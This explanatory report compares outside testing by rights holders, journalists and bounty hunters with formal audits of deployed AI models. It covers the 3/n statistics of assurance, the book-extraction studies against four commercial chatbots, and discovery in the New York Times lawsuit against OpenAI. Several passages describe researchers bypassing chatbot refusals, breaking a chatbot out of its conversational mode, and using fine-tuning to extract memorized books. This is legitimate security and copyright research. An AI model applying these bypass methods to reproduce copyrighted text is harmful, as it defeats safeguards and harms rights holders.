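# Rights holders, journalists and bounty hunters as outside auditors of deployed AI models

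## What outside testing and formal audits are

Anyone with an account can test an AI model once a company releases it as a chatbot, an image generator or a feature in other software. Authors search its answers for passages from their books. Journalists and campaign groups look for bias, false news and harm to children, and security researchers look for flaws that the developer has offered a reward for finding. All of this is outside testing, which means the testing of a released AI product by people its developer has neither hired nor given special access. A formal audit is an assessment by a designated independent body, with agreed scope, criteria and access, that ends in a report that someone must respond to.

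Financial auditors have worked in roughly this way since the nineteenth century. Formal audits of AI are new, and outsiders have done much of the work in their absence. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit these outsiders with lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of several products. Governments deciding whether to require audits, and companies deciding whether to pay for them, therefore have reason to ask whether free outside testing is enough.

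Researchers use auditing terms inconsistently. Raji and colleagues note that oversight by journalists, non-profits and academics does not conventionally count as auditing, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same people third-party auditors, provided the organisation under scrutiny did not hire them. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, classify auditors only by whether they have a contract with the audited organisation, so the "independent" auditors that EU law requires large platforms to hire count as internal. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) proposes the name "black box audits" for third-party tests made with no more access than a customer has, which is the closest of these terms to outside testing. The practical differences behind these terms are who pays the tester and what the tester gets to see.

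### Who the outside testers are

A rights holder, the person or company that owns the copyright in a work, usually wants damages or a licence fee. Showing that the model can reproduce the work helps them get either, so the natural test is to prompt for the work and compare the output with the original. A publisher has little reason to test books it does not own, or to find out how often ordinary users would get such copies.

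Journalists audit AI systems to get a story. Birhane and colleagues, who reviewed 341 academic audit studies and the practice of several other professions, looked closely at two American newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup. Both start from tips, so their investigations begin after the harm has occurred. They lack inside access, so they gather evidence by scraping websites, asking readers to donate data and building their own tools. To investigate how Amazon ranks products, The Markup trained a model to predict where a product would appear. Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists' audits had more impact than those of any other profession they examined, but they picked the two outlets for their prominence, which skews the comparison in journalists' favour.

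Campaign groups choose their targets and methods to change a policy or get a remedy for the people they represent. They use forensic analysis of phones, requests for public records, interviews and lawsuits. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, obtained an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to disability benefits in Idaho.

Bounty hunters work for payment. A bug bounty is a developer's standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws of a stated kind, so the terms of the offer largely determine what they look for. If the offer covers data theft but not biased answers, few of them will look for bias.

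A tester's motive does not discredit a finding, and a publisher with money at stake may well search harder than a neutral party would. But motive does affect which results become public. A journalist who finds nothing has no story, a bounty hunter earns no reward, and a rights holder has no evidence to take to court. Published results are therefore a poor guide to how often outside tests find nothing.

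### The steps of a formal audit

An audit begins with a mandate, which may be a law, a contract or a regulator's decision. The EU's Digital Services Act is a well-documented example, although its audits cover online platforms and search engines rather than AI models. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the European Commission can designate services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each of these must then pay for an independent audit. Providers must hire an auditor at least once a year, and 19 had published their first reports by the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU AI Act. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the act's "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate to check certain high-risk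 systems, such as biometric ones, before they go on the market.

The next step is to set the scope (what the auditor will examine) and the criteria (what counts as passing). The draft general auditing standard from ISO (2025), the international standards body, lists both before contact with the audited organisation and a check on whether the audit is feasible. Vagueness about either weakens the rest of the audit. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor should ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. Criteria can be as exact as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, which treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group as a warning sign. No such agreed criteria existed for the most capable AI models in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler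 and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system of audits for the companies that build them.

The auditor then needs access. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes, and all of them gave the auditor some way to see confidential information. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors with access rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, attack the system to test its safeguards, interview staff and confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. Auditors can also commit in writing to their questions and measures before they see any results.

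An audit report should state the audit's scope, what was excluded and why, how confident the auditor is, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. The company may correct factual errors in the draft but should not influence the auditor's conclusions.

Finally, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the provider to respond to any audit report that is not "positive". The provider must adopt an implementation report setting out its measures within one month of receiving the auditor's recommendations. It may decline a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative it has adopted.

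Outside testers have no such procedure. They pick their own target, often leave their criteria implicit, and can only hope that the developer replies. But they keep a freedom that a hired auditor may lack. Raji and colleagues say an audit may be indistinguishable in practice from a company checking itself when the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) gives this as a reason to keep researchers and civil society involved, as a check on "audit washing", the use of a weak audit to give false assurance. The Commission's rules for platform audits (EUR-Lex) also treat the audit as one source among several.

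### Levels of access

Brundage and colleagues sort access into four kinds, which two terms help explain. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the values it computes from those weights while processing an input.

| Access | What the tester can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs sent to the system and the outputs that come back |
| Grey-box | Also a partial view of its workings, such as its written-out reasoning, the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some activations |
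| White-box | Also the weights, all activations and the architecture |
| Outside-the-box | Training data and details, source code, logs, internal documents, versions without the usual refusals, and the ability to train the model further |

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could read the training records without seeing the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues also list sources that concern the company more than the model, including interviews with staff and executives, board minutes, incident reports and records of how the company used its computing power.

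A tester's access limits which questions they can answer. If a chatbot may have memorized a novel, black-box prompting can show that it reproduces passages. The training data would show whether the novel was included, even if the chatbot reproduces none of it, and only internal documents or staff could reveal whether anyone at the company knew. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outside tester may not be able to tell whether the model was trained to refuse or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters if someone finds a way around the filter.

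According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user, and the few with more depended on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" for audits. Even at the lowest, the auditor would get several versions of the model, the ability to switch off safety filters, some internal documents and interviews with key staff. The audit would take a few weeks or months and cost $300,000 to $600,000, by a rough estimate.

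### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that outside testing can substitute for a formal audit could mean that testing can find faults, estimate how common they are, or give assurance that they are absent. A test can do one of these well and be nearly useless for another.

Suppose that a product fails in a share *p* of its uses, and a tester draws *n* uses at random. Each goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

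(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the 3/n rule. If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million uses. A chatbot that answers many millions of questions a day could therefore fail thousands of times daily even though it passed every test. The tester would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one per million.

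Random testing is also a slow way to find rare faults. If a fault occurs once in a million uses, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of triggering it. A motivated outsider with a good guess can find it in far fewer tests. For example, an author who knows which book to ask for might trigger it on the first attempt. One authentic, repeatable example is enough to prove that the fault exists.

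The same shortcut makes any estimate of how common the fault is unreliable. If a campaign group writes 200 prompts designed to provoke a harmful answer and gets 40 harmful answers, the failure rate for those prompts is 20%. If prompts like them make up one in 100,000 real uses, they account for two failures per million uses. If they make up one in 100, they account for 2,000 per million. The group can't work out which figure is right from the test, because the result would be the same in both cases.

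The group lacks a record of real use, which the developer holds. An outsider can build a substitute, for example by drawing questions at random from a published list, and measure the failure rate for that list quite precisely. Thirty failures in 3,000 tests give a rate of 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. How well that rate applies to the public's use of the product depends on how closely the list resembles that use. The 3/n rule depends on the same resemblance, and it also assumes that the tester recognises every failure and that the product stays the same. Developers change their products often, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate audit conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks.

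The hardest assurance to give is that a model never does something. Even a perfect random sample of ordinary use is little help in predicting what a determined attacker could make the model do, because attackers do not behave like ordinary users. An outsider can refute a developer's claim that something never happens with a single counterexample, but no number of failed attacks will establish the claim, because the next tester may be cleverer. As Brundage and colleagues put it, the worst thing an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst harm possible.

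A formal auditor can draw on other evidence about whether the dangerous material was in the training data, how the safeguard works, and whether staff followed their own release rules. This evidence makes assurance stronger but not complete. Brundage and colleagues concede that at the lowest assurance level, the auditor would miss any deliberate concealment and would take much of what the company says on trust. Financial auditors call this difficulty the "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud while the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. Formal audits have a mixed record in practice.

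For any test of a released model, by an outsider or an auditor, four questions follow.

- What access did the testers have, and could it answer the question they posed?
- What was the design? It matters whether they drew their inputs at random, matched them in pairs or picked them to provoke a failure, and whether they reported the attempts that came to nothing.
- What did the result prove: that a fault exists, how common it is among some defined set of uses, or that it is absent within stated limits?
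- What changed afterwards, and was the test the reason?

HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and later said it would stop using facial analysis. According to Birhane and colleagues, it did so only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

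## Extracting books from four commercial chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial AI models. The researchers work at Stanford and Yale and hold no rights in the books, but they had only black-box access, so an author or publisher could run much the same test. In their best-known run, they recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter novel for about $120. Most of their other runs yielded a tenth of a book or less.

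### Memorization and the 50-token test

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model mostly learns general patterns such as grammar, but it also stores some passages almost exactly, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) counts a text as memorized if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately obtains such a copy. A model may have memorized a text even if nobody has yet found a prompt that extracts it, so extraction tests undercount memorization.

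The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 English words, long enough to make a coincidental match very unlikely. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) looked for chance overlaps in news articles newer than the largest training datasets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

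This test suits models that only continue the text they receive. A chatbot has had further training to reply in conversation and to decline some requests, so it tends to reply to the first half of a sentence from a novel rather than complete it. Nasr and colleagues showed that this can badly mislead a tester. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran ChatGPT, seemed to have memorized almost nothing until they found a way to make it stop behaving like a chatbot. It then output training data 150 times as often. For $200 they extracted more than ten thousand passages, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of public training text. They told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing.

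According to Ahmed and colleagues, the longest of those passages was a little over 4,000 characters long, or two to three pages of a novel. Nasr and colleagues had not been trying to extract whole books.

### Books in open-weight models

The first extractions of entire novels came from open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run and inspect. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 such models had memorized of 200 books.

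With the weights, a researcher can calculate how likely a passage is instead of prompting the model and waiting for it to appear. The model assigns a probability to each token, given all the text before it. The probability of a 50-token passage is the product of the 50 separate probabilities:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if a model has a 90% chance of producing each token in a 50-token passage, its chance of producing the whole passage is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about once in a thousand attempts. A black-box tester might have to pay for all thousand attempts to see such a passage, but Cooper and colleagues could find its probability with one calculation. They repeated this calculation about every ten characters throughout each book.

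Most of the models had memorized little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Its training data included Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. It had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. In the first Harry Potter novel, passages with at least a 1% chance of being reproduced covered 91% of the text, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. Given the first few words of chapter one, the model generated a near-perfect copy of the whole book. But for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model.

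AI companies facing lawsuits have used low averages like that 0.6% to argue that memorization is a rare bug. The average is correct, but copyright protects particular works, so rights holders have to test their own books. Orwell's publisher would learn almost nothing about whether a model memorized *1984* from a random sample of Books3 passages, and Kadrey would learn just as little about *Sandman Slim* from a test of *1984*.

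### How the test on commercial models worked

Ahmed and colleagues tested four models from mid-August to mid-September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried to extract thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Eleven are still in copyright in the United States, while *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are in the public domain. As a control, they also tested Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which came out on July 31, 2025, long after the training data of all four models ended, so no model should have been able to reproduce it.

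The researchers began each attempt by giving the model a short opening passage, usually part of the book's first sentence or two, and asking it to complete the passage. If the reply contained at least 60% of the missing words in one unbroken run, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text. They stopped when the model refused, when it signalled the end of the book or when they reached a fixed number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with plain requests, but the researchers first had to bypass the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

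The researchers then had to compare long outputs, some of them over 100,000 words, with the original books. An exact comparison would fail almost at once, because a long copy picks up small changes. Where Salinger's narrator in *The Catcher in the Rye* gets a big "bang" out of something, for example, Grok 3 output "kick". The researchers therefore used a measure that they call near-verbatim recall, which tolerates small gaps but ignores short matches. It works as follows:

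1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share exactly. Then search the text on either side of it for further shared runs, keeping them in the same order as in the book.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs again, this time allowing gaps of up to ten words, and discard any result shorter than 100 words.
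4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left, and divide by the number of words in the book.

Two runs can merge only if the gap between them is about as long in the output as in the book, which keeps unrelated fragments from merging. Words in the gaps do not count toward the total. In one stretch of *Frankenstein*, six runs merged into a block that spanned 150 words of the novel and added 141 to the total, the number that matched exactly. If some of the six runs had been slightly shorter, the whole block would have added nothing.

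The measure also misses passages that the model reproduces out of order. Ahmed and colleagues accepted these omissions because they would rather overlook real extraction than count a coincidental match.

A percentage can make a large amount of copying look small. The researchers recovered 4.0% of the first Harry Potter novel, about 3,200 words, from GPT-4.1. They recovered only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, but that was about 3,700 words because the book has more than 290,000. Readers of such results also need the word counts, and preferably the length of the longest recovered passage.

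### Results

The first Harry Potter novel gave these results. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper lists slightly lower shares for the same runs: 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the Books3 copy of the novel includes the first chapter of the sequel. The shares may differ because one calculation counts that chapter in the book's length and the other doesn't.

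Claude 3.7 Sonnet also output more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and about 70% of *The Hobbit*. But 34 of the 45 runs listed in the appendix recovered 10% of the book or less, and five of those produced no passage long enough to count. The most expensive run, which cost $189, recovered only 2% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the models could complete the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, so the researchers did not ask for the rest.

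Extraction of the control book failed at the same early stage with all four models, as expected. If the models had just been good at guessing how a novel might continue, some might have passed that stage. One control book is a weak check by itself, though the open-weight study had more extensive checks.

These are close to the best results the researchers could get. They looked for the settings that produced the most text from each model, and for most books they report the single most successful run. They also chose books they expected to find. The results therefore prove that extraction was possible, but they don't show how many books the models had memorized or how often ordinary customers receive copied text. The expense and effort may matter in court, because *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that US judges will find that a model contains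 a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

The figures may still understate how much text consumers could extract. Ahmed and colleagues ran their main tests through each company's API, but in early trials they also used the ChatGPT web app, where they extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*. They could not reliably do this through the API. Testers making claims about a consumer product should test that product, even if the API is easier to automate.

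### What a long match proves

A passage of 100 words has about 135 tokens. Even if a model that had never seen the passage had a 90% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would get the whole passage right less than once in a million attempts, because 0.9^135 is about 0.0000007. The real odds are far lower. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after its training data ended. Excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the model had roughly a one in ten quadrillion chance of reproducing the most likely of about 62,000 passages. When a commercial model outputs thousands of words of a novel from a one-sentence prompt, memorization is the only plausible explanation, and a model can memorize only text that was in its training data.

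This is unusually strong evidence for a black-box test. Developers rarely publish their training data, but here an outsider can prove, without seeing that data, that it included a particular text.

Extracting a passage proves that the model was trained on that passage, but not necessarily on the whole book. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably learned them from other websites and documents. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the extracted passages were in the training data, except for the four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost whole.

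A match is also weak evidence of where the developer got the text, which matters to an author who suspects piracy. To look for the source, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, searched two large collections of web text for long passages they had extracted. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear there verbatim, but only about 13% were missing when the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation. Of their 81 test books, 80 were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. That makes piracy a reasonable suspicion, but a developer could also have bought and scanned the books. A formal auditor with the training records could look up the source.

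Failure to extract a book proves much less than success. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they started afresh from each chapter of the books they were testing. The refusals resulted from the model's safeguards, so they did not show how much it had memorized. A run can also fail because the opening passage was a poor choice. An author who gets only refusals still does not know whether the developer used the book.

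Ahmed and colleagues also decline to rank the four models. They adjusted the settings separately for each one, bypassed refusals on only two of them and usually report one run per book. They tried nine combinations of settings on every book with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the amount of text they recovered varied considerably. The difference between 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore come from how they ran the test. A fair ranking would need many more books and the same conditions for every model. An auditor with access to the weights could instead calculate the probability of each passage, as Cooper and colleagues did for the Llama models.

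### What the developers did

Ahmed and colleagues found in August 2025 that their procedure worked. On September 9 they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. The researchers mention no acknowledgement from xAI.

On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app. They give no reason for its withdrawal. Companies regularly retire older models, so the timing is weak evidence that the notice had any effect. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on December 9. The researchers published their results in January 2026.

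It is hard to tell from this record whether the test led to any particular fix. The companies did not have to say what they had changed or explain why they had changed nothing, whereas an online platform must do so after a critical audit under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Extraction after further training

Developers have since replaced all four models. Liu and colleagues published a larger study in March 2026, but it used models of the same generation or older: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. A publisher cannot learn from either study how much text the models on sale at the end of 2026 would output.

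Liu and colleagues instead used fine-tuning, which some companies offer so that customers can train a model further on their own examples. They fine-tuned the three models to turn plot summaries into prose in the style of a given author, then gave each model summaries of passages from books not used in this training. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels output passages from books by more than 30 other authors, and the longest unbroken run exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

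That last figure uses a much looser measure than near-verbatim recall. The researchers collected 100 outputs for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words. They marked every word of the book that was part of a run of five or more words also found in any of those outputs, then reported the share of the book they marked.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this procedure is invalid. Five words can easily match by chance, as in Cooper's invented example, "two cups on the table". The summaries are also a problem because they supply names, events and even some of the book's own phrases in the right order. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a capable model can rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary. They also did not run the whole procedure on books published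 after the models' training, which would have shown how high a book can score when the model cannot have memorized it.

One of their own checks suggests that such a score could be substantial. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real novels and tested it on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. It scored 19.4%, although the longest run in any single output was only 18 words. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that fine-tuning on synthetic text extracts very little. Cooper points out that if so, the same score in the main results cannot mean that a fifth of a book was extracted.

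Cooper also complains that the study does not report how long the matches were. A version of the paper does report this, and the figures mostly support the criticism. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the marked words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Long runs were far more common for a few books, with GPT-4o's runs of at least 50 words covering 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Chance cannot explain runs of that length, and Cooper accepts that the longest ones in the study are genuine extraction. An author could reasonably rely on the long runs from their own book, but should not rely on the headline percentage.

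Cooper co-authored both the commercial and the open-weight studies, which use competing measures, and so has a stake in the dispute. However, the objections are easy to check against the published method, and the first two would apply no matter who raised them.

The fine-tuning study does strengthen the case that a chatbot's refusal to reproduce a text doesn't prove the model hasn't memorized it. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B before and after its training as a chatbot, so Liu and colleagues could test the two versions on the same books. The earlier version output unbroken runs of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot version scored far lower, but fine-tuning it on Murakami brought much of the text back. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the score is disputed. Even so, the result fits Nasr and colleagues' 2023 finding from ChatGPT that chatbot training can hide memorized text without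 removing it.

But the public does not use these fine-tuned models, so the study is much better evidence of what the weights contain than of what an ordinary customer would see. Liu and colleagues do not report their costs, but Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 for each of the 81 books. The output was a set of fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. Cooper published the critique in September 2026, after current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study in copyright cases.

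## Rights holders' tests as evidence in court

A rights holder who finds their own work in a chatbot's output can use the result as evidence in court. The developer's lawyers will challenge the test, but the court can also order the developer to hand over records that outside testers could not get. Both have happened in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

### The Times's hundred examples

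The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint gives a hundred examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, reproducing long passages of Times articles almost word for word. The newspaper had given the model the opening of each article and let it continue the text, much as Ahmed and colleagues later did with novels.

OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), OpenAI also called the copying a bug and said the Times had exploited it with "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use. The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" and referred the court to Exhibit J, which shows the prompts beside the outputs.

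Typing the first lines of an article into a chatbot isn't hacking in the usual sense of breaking into a computer system. The number of attempts is a stronger objection. If the paper made 20,000 attempts, its success rate was 0.5% with prompts designed to succeed, and Exhibit J leaves out the failures. The exhibit is still good evidence that GPT-4 had memorized parts of those hundred articles, but it is poor evidence of how many others the model had memorized or how often readers got copies by asking ordinary questions.

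Plaintiffs need much less than this to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, where they only need a plausible claim. Judge Sidney Stein let the Times's main claims continue in April 2025. That October he did the same for a group of writers whose case he is hearing alongside the Times's. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). The writers had not attached the outputs to their complaint, but submitted them after OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claim, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains.

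### What OpenAI had to disclose

Before a trial, American courts make each side hand over relevant evidence, a process called discovery. The Times and four other news publishers used discovery to examine OpenAI's training data, its internal tests and its records of users' conversations.

OpenAI let the news publishers suing it search the training data in a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops it supplied. In a motion filed in July 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI engineers later erased their programs and search results. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI blames a settings change that the Times had requested and says the newspaper only had to rerun its searches.

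The inspection achieved far more than Exhibit J did. The publishers' experts now contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The Times and the Daily News group seek immediate judgment only on articles whose copy in OpenAI's data contains at least 80% of the original's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. The publishers also say that OpenAI obtained 1.8 million Times articles in a research collection licensed only for non-commercial use, a restriction that a chatbot's output could not have revealed.

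OpenAI had also been running its own tests. The News Plaintiffs describe an internal project called Giraffe, which built tools to search both the training data and tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations. They say OpenAI ran some of its evaluations in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times wrote to complain about its use of articles. The results are redacted in the public version of the motion. OpenAI told the court that the project addressed a different but closely related question from the publishers'.

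The conversations are the only direct record of what ordinary users received. The publishers asked for 120 million of them and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then resisted handing over even those, because they belonged to people with no part in the case. OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate. Stein rejected its appeal in January 2026.

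By then OpenAI had delivered a version with 19 billion redactions, which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called "unusable". A more readable version arrived a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Those conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

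### What the tests found

OpenAI summarised both sides' results in September 2026, in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*. The publishers might describe their own experiments differently.

| Who ran the test | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies |
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, with over 68,000 outputs | No verbatim copies |
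| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | 2.3% of the text, on average |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts designed to extract articles, some to unreleased models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and under 4.4% of the text of each, on average |

Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest verbatim passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. Ordinary users therefore seem to have received copied article text very rarely, and in short passages. But OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models every week. If each of them had one conversation a week like those in the sample, about 1,200 of those conversations would contain a verbatim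 copy.

The test of 710 articles is weaker than it looks from its 68,000 outputs, because many of them concerned the same article. The 3/*n* rule is better applied to the articles. With no failures among 710, as many as 0.4% of all the articles, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million, could still be open to copying by the same kind of prompt.

The publishers' own test results also look different when counted by article. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles. If the experts extracted parts of 2.6% of those, they extracted text from more than 150,000 articles, compared with a hundred in Exhibit J. The publishers argue that damages should be calculated per article, so this count could matter more to them than the rate per conversation. OpenAI stresses how little of each article came out, and points out that Google won an earlier case even though experts had extracted 16% of the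 text of books from Google Books.

The two sides also disagree about whether the sample is sound. The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample, and left too few in which ChatGPT had searched the web. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

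The replacements alone cannot explain the low rate. Even if copying was ten times as common in the missing tenth as in the rest, the corrected rate would be only 1.9 times as high. Conversations that users deleted or held in ChatGPT's temporary mode are harder to allow for. People who asked for paywalled articles may have been more likely to use these options, and nobody can check this now. In an *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to keep all such records from then on, but both sides agreed to end that duty in October.

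Discovery gave the publishers much of the access that Brundage and colleagues recommend for formal auditors, but slowly and at great expense. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity. That is over 40 times the highest cost estimate for the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. Each expert in a lawsuit also works for one side and looks only for what helps or hurts that side's claims. The public has to rely on redacted briefs, in which each side picks the figures that help its case.

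### The case in late 2026

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The central one is whether training on the articles was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges consider four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

The US government had taken OpenAI's side three days earlier. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice argues that training is fair use and that the court should judge it separately from anything the model later outputs. It accepts that outputs that reconstruct a copyrighted work may not be fair use, and says courts can assess them case by case. But it argues that a "tiny sliver of anomalous" copies could not justify restricting training or imposing massive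 liability for outputs in general. On this view, Exhibit J could support the Times's claims over particular articles but not its case against the training itself. The publishers asked the court to give the statement no weight, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

The publishers have not yet asked for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs. PPC Land reports that they are pressing this claim only against Microsoft until the court decides whether to penalise OpenAI over the missing conversations.

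On October 6, Judge Stein barred the authors who are also suing OpenAI from relying on a study of how AI-written text dilutes the market for books (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). OpenAI had complained that the authors' lawyers paid for the study without disclosing it. The order is only one paragraph long, but a rights holder who commissions a test would be wise to disclose it.

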